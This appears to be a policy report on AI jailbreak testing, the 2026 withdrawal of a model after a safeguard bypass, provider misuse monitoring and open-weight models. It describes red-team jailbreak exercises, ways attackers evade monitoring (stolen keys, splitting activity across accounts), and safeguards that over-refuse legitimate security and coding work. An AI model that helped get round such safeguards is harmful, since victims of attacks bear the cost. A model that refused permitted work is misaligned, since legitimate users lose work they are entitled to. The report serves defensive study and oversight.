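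The new safeguards may also block more legitimate requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These tests were about biology, but when OpenAI tested a wider range of subjects, it found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. OpenAI warns that the resistance of GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the series, may also partly reflect a tendency to refuse too much.

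Anthropic has said less about its later models. In the system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity, the highest level on its scale. This does not rule out one at the level below, which would still be serious. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic also reduced false positives compared with Fable 5 at launch.

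Fable 5.2 replaced it on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer the model to everyone. Anthropic judges the model to be at least as well protected as its predecessor, but a security team cannot compare that judgement with AISI's six hours or 0DIN's 11.

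### How testers differ from attackers

Testers often have advantages that criminals lack. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and internal guidance on what the model should refuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections and enforcement so that AISI could examine the others separately.

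The four teams that attacked Astra had grey-box access, which lies between black-box and white-box. They used a special API that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, so they could tell which stage to work on next. An ordinary user sees only a refusal. OpenAI's internal testers could see more, including Astra's reasoning and the rules its safeguards apply.

Ordinary attackers also risk losing their accounts. OpenAI can make the model refuse more requests from an account that looks dangerous, so the safeguards may become stricter while an attacker is still experimenting. A red team faces neither obstacle if the provider has suspended enforcement for the test. AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 therefore likely underestimates the time a typical criminal would have needed, though nobody has measured by how much.

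Attackers have advantages too. They can keep trying as long as the model is available, and there may be thousands of them. They can wait for someone else to publish a jailbreak. They may also take over a vetted defender's account. A well-funded government could hire people as skilled as AISI's experts, but they would not have AISI's access to the provider's systems.

If four teams with unusual access find nothing, attackers with less access will probably struggle too, but one of them may have an idea that none of the teams tried.

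### What delay and repair are worth

The tests show that safeguards don't reliably keep dangerous abilities from skilled attackers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that they do, but customers and governments may assume it when a company describes a model as safe to release. The results up to GPT-5.6 don't support that assumption, and although Fable 5 and Astra did better, testers may have missed some jailbreaks.

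Safeguards that experts can break may still be useful, depending on how long a jailbreak takes to find and how long it works before the provider fixes the weakness. Suppose an attacker needs T hours to find a universal jailbreak, can use it for L hours, and starts looking for another as soon as it fails. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for L/(T + L) of the time.

If attackers need six hours to find a jailbreak (T) and it works for 48 hours before the provider fixes it (L), they have a working jailbreak 89% of the time, and the safeguards offer little protection. If finding one takes 40 times as long, or 240 hours, the share falls to 17%. But if the provider doesn't notice that jailbreak for 60 days, the share rises again to 86%. Providers therefore need to make jailbreaks hard to find and also fix them quickly.

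Fixing a safeguard takes more than blocking one attack. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July blocks the technique behind the US export controls in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who repeated a request 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. They would probably also have sent the provider dozens of blocked requests from the same account. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques, which is why AISI's expectation of similar attacks on GPT-5.6 matters more than OpenAI's success in stopping the ones it knew about.

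OpenAI has a team on call at all hours to investigate new jailbreaks of Astra. Nobody can do this for downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so L has no limit for them. Even an imperfect safeguard on a hosted model therefore makes some attackers repeat work they would need to do only once with an open-weight model, provided the open-weight model is good enough for the attack.

The extra cost will deter some attackers much more than others. At $200 an hour, 240 hours of expert work costs $48,000, which is too much for a teenager who wants to deface a website but very little for a gang that expects a ransom of several million dollars. The finder can also share the jailbreak, so the next user may pay nothing. But wide sharing makes it easier for the provider to find and fix the weakness. The most dangerous jailbreaks may be those that a few skilled attackers keep to themselves, because the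 provider can discover them only from how the attackers use the model.

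## What did the suspension of Claude Fable 5 show?

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak and repaired its safeguards. It considered the jailbreak minor and withdrew the model only because the US government ordered it to. The case supports both sides of the argument about hosting, because Anthropic could switch the model off everywhere and return it with a repair, but its customers lost access within hours and could do nothing about it.

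### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to trusted defenders in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5's safeguards that week, found a way past them and told Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government heard about the finding almost by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

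On Friday 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. At 5:21 pm Eastern time Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

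On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The two sides disagree about what led to the order. David Sacks wrote that the administration acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government considered Fable a threat. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company that thinks a finding is harmless could easily spend the 90 minutes before a deadline arguing.

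The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a second concern, that China might have gained access to Mythos. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some export limits on AI may be justified, questioned whether national security was the real motive. Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, so outsiders cannot tell how much each concern mattered.

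### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government feared that the same method would give access to much more of the model's ability. Only the safeguards separate Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, which can find flaws and combine them into complete attacks. Somebody had got past those safeguards within three days, which gave officials reason to worry even if the first results were modest.

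Anthropic replied that the results gave attackers nothing new. It tried the same tasks on other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and that they needed several manual steps to get their results. She considered the model's behaviour ordinary defensive work, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She was apparently the only outside expert who had read the report at that point,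 so others could not check her reading of it.

These replies are good evidence that the results in the report were not dangerous. They don't fully address the government's fear, because known and planted flaws are a weak test of a model's abilities. If the flaws are easy, strong and weak models will both find them, so comparing the models won't show whether the bypass would also have worked on a flaw that only Mythos 5 could find. A better test would be to try the bypass on difficult, unpublished flaws and compare the results with those of Mythos 5.

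Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 would have done much worse than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said that nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel and have it find all the security bugs, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's opinion carries weight because CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, but this account of its opinion comes from Anthropic.

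*Who pulls the plug?*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, objects that Anthropic cannot call its model uniquely dangerous and also dismiss a jailbreak of that model as giving attackers no advantage. The two claims are compatible if the jailbreak reached only abilities that other models share. But Anthropic had spent two months warning about what Mythos could do, so officials understandably did not take its reassurance on trust.

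Anthropic also warned that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies could release almost nothing. Later events support this. AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that were far more serious than anything Anthropic and Moussouris describe in the Amazon report, but OpenAI still released the model in July.

### The security professionals' letter

On 15 June a group of security professionals published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to reverse the order. Stamos organised the letter, and about 100 people, including employees of Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom, had signed it by the time Kahn (2026) reported on it in Fortune.

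The signatories argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. They asked the government to consult industry and academics and make rules through a democratic process. They also wanted enforcement to be transparent, give companies time to fix problems, and go no further than public safety required, as Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports.

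Most of the letter's signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of how much defenders value these models than of what the bypass unlocked. Their two main arguments are also in tension. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, since GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could do similar work. If so, the bypass added little danger, but defenders also lost little when the models became unavailable.

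The Glasswing partners, who had been using Mythos 5, probably lost the most. Fable 5 was already refusing so much security work that, according to the signatories, defenders joked about it on launch day. The demands about process mattered more to these defenders, because those demands would apply equally to a model they relied on.

### A repair with a price

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new safety classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic expects the model's answers in the remaining cases to be too vague to help an attacker.

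Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but Moussouris was right about the harm to defenders, because the classifier also blocks harmless coding work that Fable 5's safety margin had allowed.

By Anthropic's own account, the repair's security benefit was small. A request that the classifier blocks goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had reproduced both the flaws and the demonstration. If Opus 4.8 answers, the user may get much the same help from a model that Anthropic considers safe to offer. The repair's main benefit was therefore probably that it allowed Fable 5 to return.

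### How to score a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses to rate flaws.

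The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a provisional level. The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding as an illustration, not an official rating.

| Criterion | Question | Illustrative judgement |
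|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | None: weaker models gave the same results |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | Moderate: it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns it into a working attack? | Low: the researchers needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | High: the press described it within days |

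If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's evidence, this jailbreak would get that rating. If further tests had shown that the bypass let the model find flaws that no other available model could, the capability gain might have scored three or four, and the technique's wide publicity would have raised the total further. The scale could not have settled the dispute in June, but it would have shown both sides that they needed to measure the capability gain first.

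Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, because the model produced something severe by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or because the provider has no quick repair when the jailbreak relies on one of the model's basic abilities. Moussouris argued that the government should not intervene because the behaviour could not be fixed without damaging the model. Under the scale, the same argument could support a higher rating.

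The capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have given an attacker a large advantage. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This makes sense for judging a single jailbreak, but it can hide a problem that several providers share. If three companies' models all provide the same dangerous help, each company can rate its own jailbreak at zero because the help is available from the other two. Attackers would lose that help only if all three companies fixed their models, and even that would not be enough if an open-weight model also provided it.

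The companies drafting the scale also have an interest in low ratings, since a high one might bring another order like Lutnick's. An independent body could reduce this conflict by assigning the ratings or checking a sample of them. Governments would still have to decide what to do at each level, because a severity rating doesn't show whether withdrawing a model would do more good than harm.

### What withdrawal can achieve

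Less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, no customer could use Fable 5 through Anthropic. Amazon's cloud service removed the model at Anthropic's request and Microsoft's services lost it too, according to The State of AI. If the bypass had been as dangerous as the government feared, the shutdown would have stopped attackers from using it while Anthropic worked on a fix. When the model came back, every user got the new classifier, so attackers could not keep using the old version.

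Nobody could have withdrawn Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that produced the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Withdrawal therefore protects the public most when no downloadable model offers the same help. According to Anthropic's evidence, one did in June, so the suspension shows that withdrawal is possible, but not that it prevented any attacks.

The withdrawal also affected more people than the order targeted. The government had restricted access only for foreigners, but Americans lost both models too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Even the Glasswing defenders lost Mythos 5, although they were vetted and did not need a bypass. The first of them got it back after two weeks. A provider that knew which of its users were foreign could have cut off only those users.

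### Losing a model overnight

Operators normally get notice when a provider plans to retire a model. When Claude Fable 5 was suspended, sessions failed while customers were using them, and new requests went to a weaker model. Forrester's *Total Recall* treats this as a separate kind of risk, unrelated to how capable a model is. Operators also have to ask who can switch the model off and how little warning they might get.

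*This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) reports that European companies were unsettled that a foreign government could cut off systems they used every day "with no warning and no appeal". They had relied on American software for decades without taking that risk seriously. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had considered the possibility until that weekend.

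The suspension also affected American companies. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, had a contract for access to Fable 5 and was building the model into its products. It also employed developers in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never decided whether the order was lawful.

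There were serious doubts about whether export rules covered access to the model. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company confidentially that it needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who prompts the model receives only its answers, not its weights or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It might reply that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train a copy, but the essay finds this argument weak. Handing over the weights probably would count as releasing technology.

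Operators could not test any of these arguments in time. The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and the department had given no details of its concern, even to Anthropic. White-box access to Fable 5 would not have helped, because the information behind the order was held by the government and in Amazon's report. A contract would have given little protection, even with the transition period that DORA requires, because a supplier is unlikely to keep a service running if doing so is a crime.

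The risk remained after the controls ended. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the government before a release. Anthropic has since promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. This may prevent another surprise for Anthropic, but it does not entitle customers to notice.

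The damage was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, as the research firm Gartner notes. Few operators could have moved important systems to it in that time. An order against a model that thousands of companies had used for a year would do far more harm.

### What operators used instead

The simplest fallback was an older model from the same provider. Some users went back to Opus 4.8, and one kept a session open from before the shutdown, hoping the older model would benefit from Fable 5's earlier work. The newsletter Every recommends saving records of a model's work in advance, because its plans, edits and mistakes remain useful after the model becomes unavailable.

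Going back to an older model can weaken a system's security. Opus 4.8, for example, was much more vulnerable to prompt injection than the model underlying Fable 5. A bank that switched back to Opus 4.8 overnight would have needed tighter permissions for its agent, or at least test results showing that the existing permissions were still safe.

Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI instead to strengthen its cyber defences, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Switching providers protects against trouble at one company, but the US government could send OpenAI the same kind of letter. To guard against that, an operator needs a provider in another country or a model it can run itself.

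The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the shutdown and advertised it as a model that nobody could withdraw. Its shares rose by more than 30% in a day. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told Gordon that companies and governments would "definitely be exploring" models from France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and China. But Chinese models already held the top four places on the gateway OpenRouter in the week of the order, so their popularity cannot be mainly a reaction to it. Price was probably a larger reason, since a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5.

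It is hard to tell how many operators switched, because most of the reports from June describe what companies were considering, and some of the people quoted sell alternatives. Warner said there was no ready alternative "sitting in a drawer", and that most of the executives he spoke to still put cost and performance ahead of independence. He advised companies to reduce their most critical dependencies while alternatives improve. For an operator, that could mean keeping a tested open-weight model for the few services that must not stop, and accepting that the rest might be unavailable for a few weeks.

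## What does a provider's monitoring catch?

A provider that finds a few people misusing a hosted model can act against them without withdrawing the model from everyone else. It can do this even after its safeguards have failed and the model has helped them. Reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show that monitoring catches some serious attackers, though often after they have stolen a lot of data.

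### From a suspicious request to a ban

Investigators can take longer and use more evidence than a filter that blocks requests, which has to decide within seconds, usually from a single conversation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company gets its leads from detection software, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Its investigators work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. They may also warn the victims and the authorities.

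Linking requests is useful because one request is usually weak evidence. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and investigators look for signs that are each twice as common among attackers as among other users. One sign raises the probability that an account belongs to an attacker to only about 0.02%. Twenty independent signs multiply the odds by about a million, which raises the probability to 99%. But if the attacker spreads the same activity over ten accounts, each account shows only two signs, and the probability for each is 0.04%. The provider then has to link the accounts, for instance through connection and payment details.

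In practice, signs of misuse are not independent. A security tester hired by a company to attack its own systems will show many of them at once, so a person should review the account before the provider closes it.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 for violations of all kinds. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had both helped find these accounts, and Anthropic afterwards updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous users.

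### Thirty days of stored conversations

A provider can link only the conversations it has kept. Some business customers had negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all the model's prompts and answers for 30 days, even when customers reached it through another company's cloud. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that this rule overrode zero-retention agreements.

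Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives two reasons for the rule. First, the most sophisticated misuse can spread many tasks over several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Second, attackers use stolen customer logins, and a provider can hardly detect this unless it knows how the customer normally behaves. Anthropic adds that it has never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission.

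The privacy risk is considerable. If the bank's assistant answered 100,000 emails a day with Fable 5, Anthropic would hold about three million of them at any time. An intruder at Anthropic might steal them, or a court might order the company to hand them over. Many businesses must also follow strict rules on who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety, and Anthropic's reviewers would not be authorized.

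In August OpenAI announced it was testing an alternative, Private Safety Processing, with early customers. The system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal while preserving zero retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Anthropic announced its own alternative the next month. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account and under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the logs for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the logs. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes this as a reversal after companies objected. But according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company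 is offering the new system in phases to organisations that have difficulty with retention, and the standard policy still applies to other commercial customers.

The new system suits a bank whose API key has been stolen, because the bank wants to know about the theft. It would be much less useful if the customer were the attacker, since the warning would go to the attacker. Anthropic may also find it harder to recognise one attacker who is active at several customers, because each customer has a separate store of logs.

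### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case of misuse is a spying operation that Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people made a few important decisions.

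Anthropic detected what it called suspicious activity and spent ten days working out how far the operation extended. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse.

The safeguards had failed, because the attackers had already used Claude in successful break-ins. Monitoring ended the group's use of those accounts, but it is hard to say how many organisations this saved, since most of the targets might have escaped anyway. Claude's mistakes also held the attackers back, because it sometimes reported login details that did not work.

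### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table lists the main hacking cases.

| Attackers, according to Anthropic | Targets | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Russian state espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Took email from at least eight organisations and 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
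| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Many companies; one break-in exposed about 200 customers of a software supplier | Took more than a terabyte from one technology company, including millions of payment card records |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organisations | Took student data and citizens' records, and entered a retailer's live systems |
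| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, including political parties and media | Entered at least 14 and took records of party donors and members |
| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days, besides earlier victims | Took one AI company's API keys, but never reached the unreleased Claude model they wanted |

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case, strengthened its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. In the ShinyHunters case it also contacted victims. But by the time Anthropic acted, every group in the table had taken something valuable, and the hacktivist, working alone, had got into a third of the targets.

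Stolen API keys partly explain the delay. The hacktivist used only Anthropic customers' keys for a month, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. To the provider, such requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, and they are mixed with that customer's own. An operator can help by guarding its keys as carefully as its passwords, replacing them regularly and checking its usage for unexplained activity.

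The attackers were also fast. One ShinyHunters break-in went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a case from Google in which attackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. A ban the next day would protect only later victims. The problem may grow. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous agents.

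### What gives attackers away

Anthropic says little about how it first found the hackers in the table. It does say that it found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic then removed the account and built automated detection for similar behaviour.

OpenAI's cases also show how much outside information and attackers' carelessness can help a provider catch misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who tried to develop malware with ChatGPT and posted evidence of this in a Telegram channel. In another case published the same day, someone had registered an account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI banned the accounts in both cases.

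The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) belonged to a Chinese influence operation that tried to shape opinion and did not break into any systems. Its members reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and asked it to polish internal work reports that revealed how they were trying to avoid detection. OpenAI banned them, but at least one image linked to the operation had already appeared on X. A provider that stores conversations can thus learn things about a group that its victims would never see, though a more disciplined group would not put its internal reports into the model.

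Google found its most serious case without monitoring a model. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned to use a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool to attack many victims at once. Google found their exploit, told the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began. It had high confidence that the criminals had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe they had used its own model, Gemini. If another provider hosted the model, that provider may never have noticed the misuse.

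Google also catches misuse of Gemini. APT45, a North Korean group, sent the model thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google usually responds by disabling the accounts. According to SecurityBrief US, Google had disrupted several more campaigns this way by September and used what it observed to improve its models' safety systems.

### Why nobody knows the detection rate

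These cases show that providers detect some misuse that their safeguards had not prevented. The share they detect is unknown because nobody has counted the cases they miss. The 832 accounts that Anthropic studied could be 90% of about 920 such accounts, or 1% of 83,200. A rise in bans would not reveal the share either, since it could result from better detection or more misuse.

The provider also chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot read the conversations behind them. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. Some outside confirmation exists, such as Microsoft's own July report on part of the Russian espionage campaign. But a provider has little reason to publicise an attack it noticed only after the victim complained.

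Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos needs the same caution. The public had access to Fable for only about two months of the period, and any harmful help from Opus 4.8, Fable's fallback in Anthropic's apps, would count as misuse of Opus. The statement is consistent with Fable having strong safeguards, but also with Anthropic having missed something.

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate numbers they cannot count directly, could be used to estimate how many attacks involve a provider's model. Suppose victims and incident responders discover 40 attacks that used the model, and the provider had already caught 10 of them. Its detection rate is then roughly 25%. If it has caught 60 attacks in total, the true number is about 60 × 40/10 = 240.

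The estimate assumes that the two groups find attacks independently. In practice, both groups spot clumsy attackers more easily, which would make the provider's detection look better than it is. Victims also rarely know which model an attacker used. An independent body could match some of the attacks by comparing confidential lists from providers and incident responders.

A provider could run a simpler check by hiring testers to imitate an attack campaign from ordinary accounts, without telling its monitoring staff. It could then publish how many testers it caught and how long that took. Jailbreak tests don't measure this if the provider suspends enforcement during the test.

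### Do serious attackers avoid monitored models?

Anthropic's September cases are evidence against Saxe's claim that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on monitored models. The Russian espionage group used Claude at every stage of its work, from choosing targets to sorting what it had stolen. The criminals who attacked 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, which suggests they thought a better hosted model was worth the risk.

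Criminals also sell one another access to hosted models. In February Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on a criminal service that claimed to have an independent model but ran on jailbroken commercial ones. Its operators could have avoided jailbreaking by downloading an open-weight model, so they presumably found the commercial models better, cheaper or easier to run.

Other attackers use open-weight models. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google's researchers have seen attackers use both commercial and open-weight models to work on vulnerabilities, exploits and malware. SiliconANGLE describes a suspected Chinese group that appears to have run open-weight models on computing power stolen from its victims. Some groups combine several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, so a provider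 may see only the part that looks harmless.

None of this shows how attackers divide between hosted and open-weight models. A provider sees only the people who use its own service, so an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with any provider. Investigators usually learn of private use only if they obtain the attacker's files or servers. Published cases therefore almost certainly understate the use of open-weight models, and some of the most careful attackers may be behaving as Saxe expected.

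Enough serious attackers use hosted models to matter for policy. This strengthens Saxe's case for monitoring and rapid response, because there is more to catch than Saxe supposed, and weakens the argument that restrictions on hosted models mostly obstruct defenders. Saxe's view that AI has mainly improved existing tactics is better supported. Anthropic found that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, though AI had made familiar ones much faster and cheaper.

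### Does driving attackers elsewhere protect anyone?

Anthropic accuses Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train its own models. Anthropic saw Zhipu try to copy Fable's hacking skills and give up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

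Zhipu is a competitor of Anthropic's and was not trying to break into anyone's systems, so a criminal gang may behave differently. Still, the case shows that strict safeguards on one model can lead people to use the least protected model that is good enough. The safeguards kept Fable's abilities from Zhipu, but the public benefited only to the extent that the other models were less capable.

The same reasoning applies to bans. If a gang carries out ten successful attacks a month with a hosted model and could manage six with the best alternative, a permanent ban prevents four a month. If the alternative is just as good, the ban prevents only the attacks the gang would have made while switching, perhaps two or three if switching takes a week.

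Organised criminals can usually afford an alternative. The Russian-speaking criminals in Anthropic's report sought to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from a single victim's data, far more than the roughly $17,000 a month it might cost to rent a server to run GLM-5.2. They could also have stolen the computing power, though its owner might have noticed.

Banned users can also come back. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that returned after OpenAI had disrupted it. Anthropic can now require proof of identity for suspicious accounts, which makes returning harder but gives attackers another reason to steal honest customers' accounts.

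A ban also has a drawback for defenders, because once an attacker moves to a private model, the provider can no longer watch them, warn their next victims or learn from their mistakes. Delaying the ban might reveal more of the group's accounts and targets, but the model could be helping with more break-ins in the meantime. In 2025, Anthropic banned accounts while the investigation continued, which was a reasonable compromise. A provider's warning is useful to the bank, but the bank still needs its own alerts, because an attacker with a downloaded model will never trigger a warning from the provider.

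## How soon can attackers run comparable models themselves?

An attacker who runs a downloaded model avoids monitoring by providers but may have to use a weaker model. The capability gap is the time by which open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. If a hosted model becomes able to find a new class of flaws today and the gap is five months, defenders have about five months to repair those flaws before attackers can search for them unobserved. In most 2026 measurements of hacking ability, the gap was between four and seven months.

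### AISI's study of July 2026

The most detailed public measurement of the gap between open-weight and hosted models is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for older hosted models that had done about as well. The gap is the time between the release of the hosted model and that of the open-weight model.

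The first test had 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill such as finding flaws or breaking ciphers. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. Those two models came out four months earlier. V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

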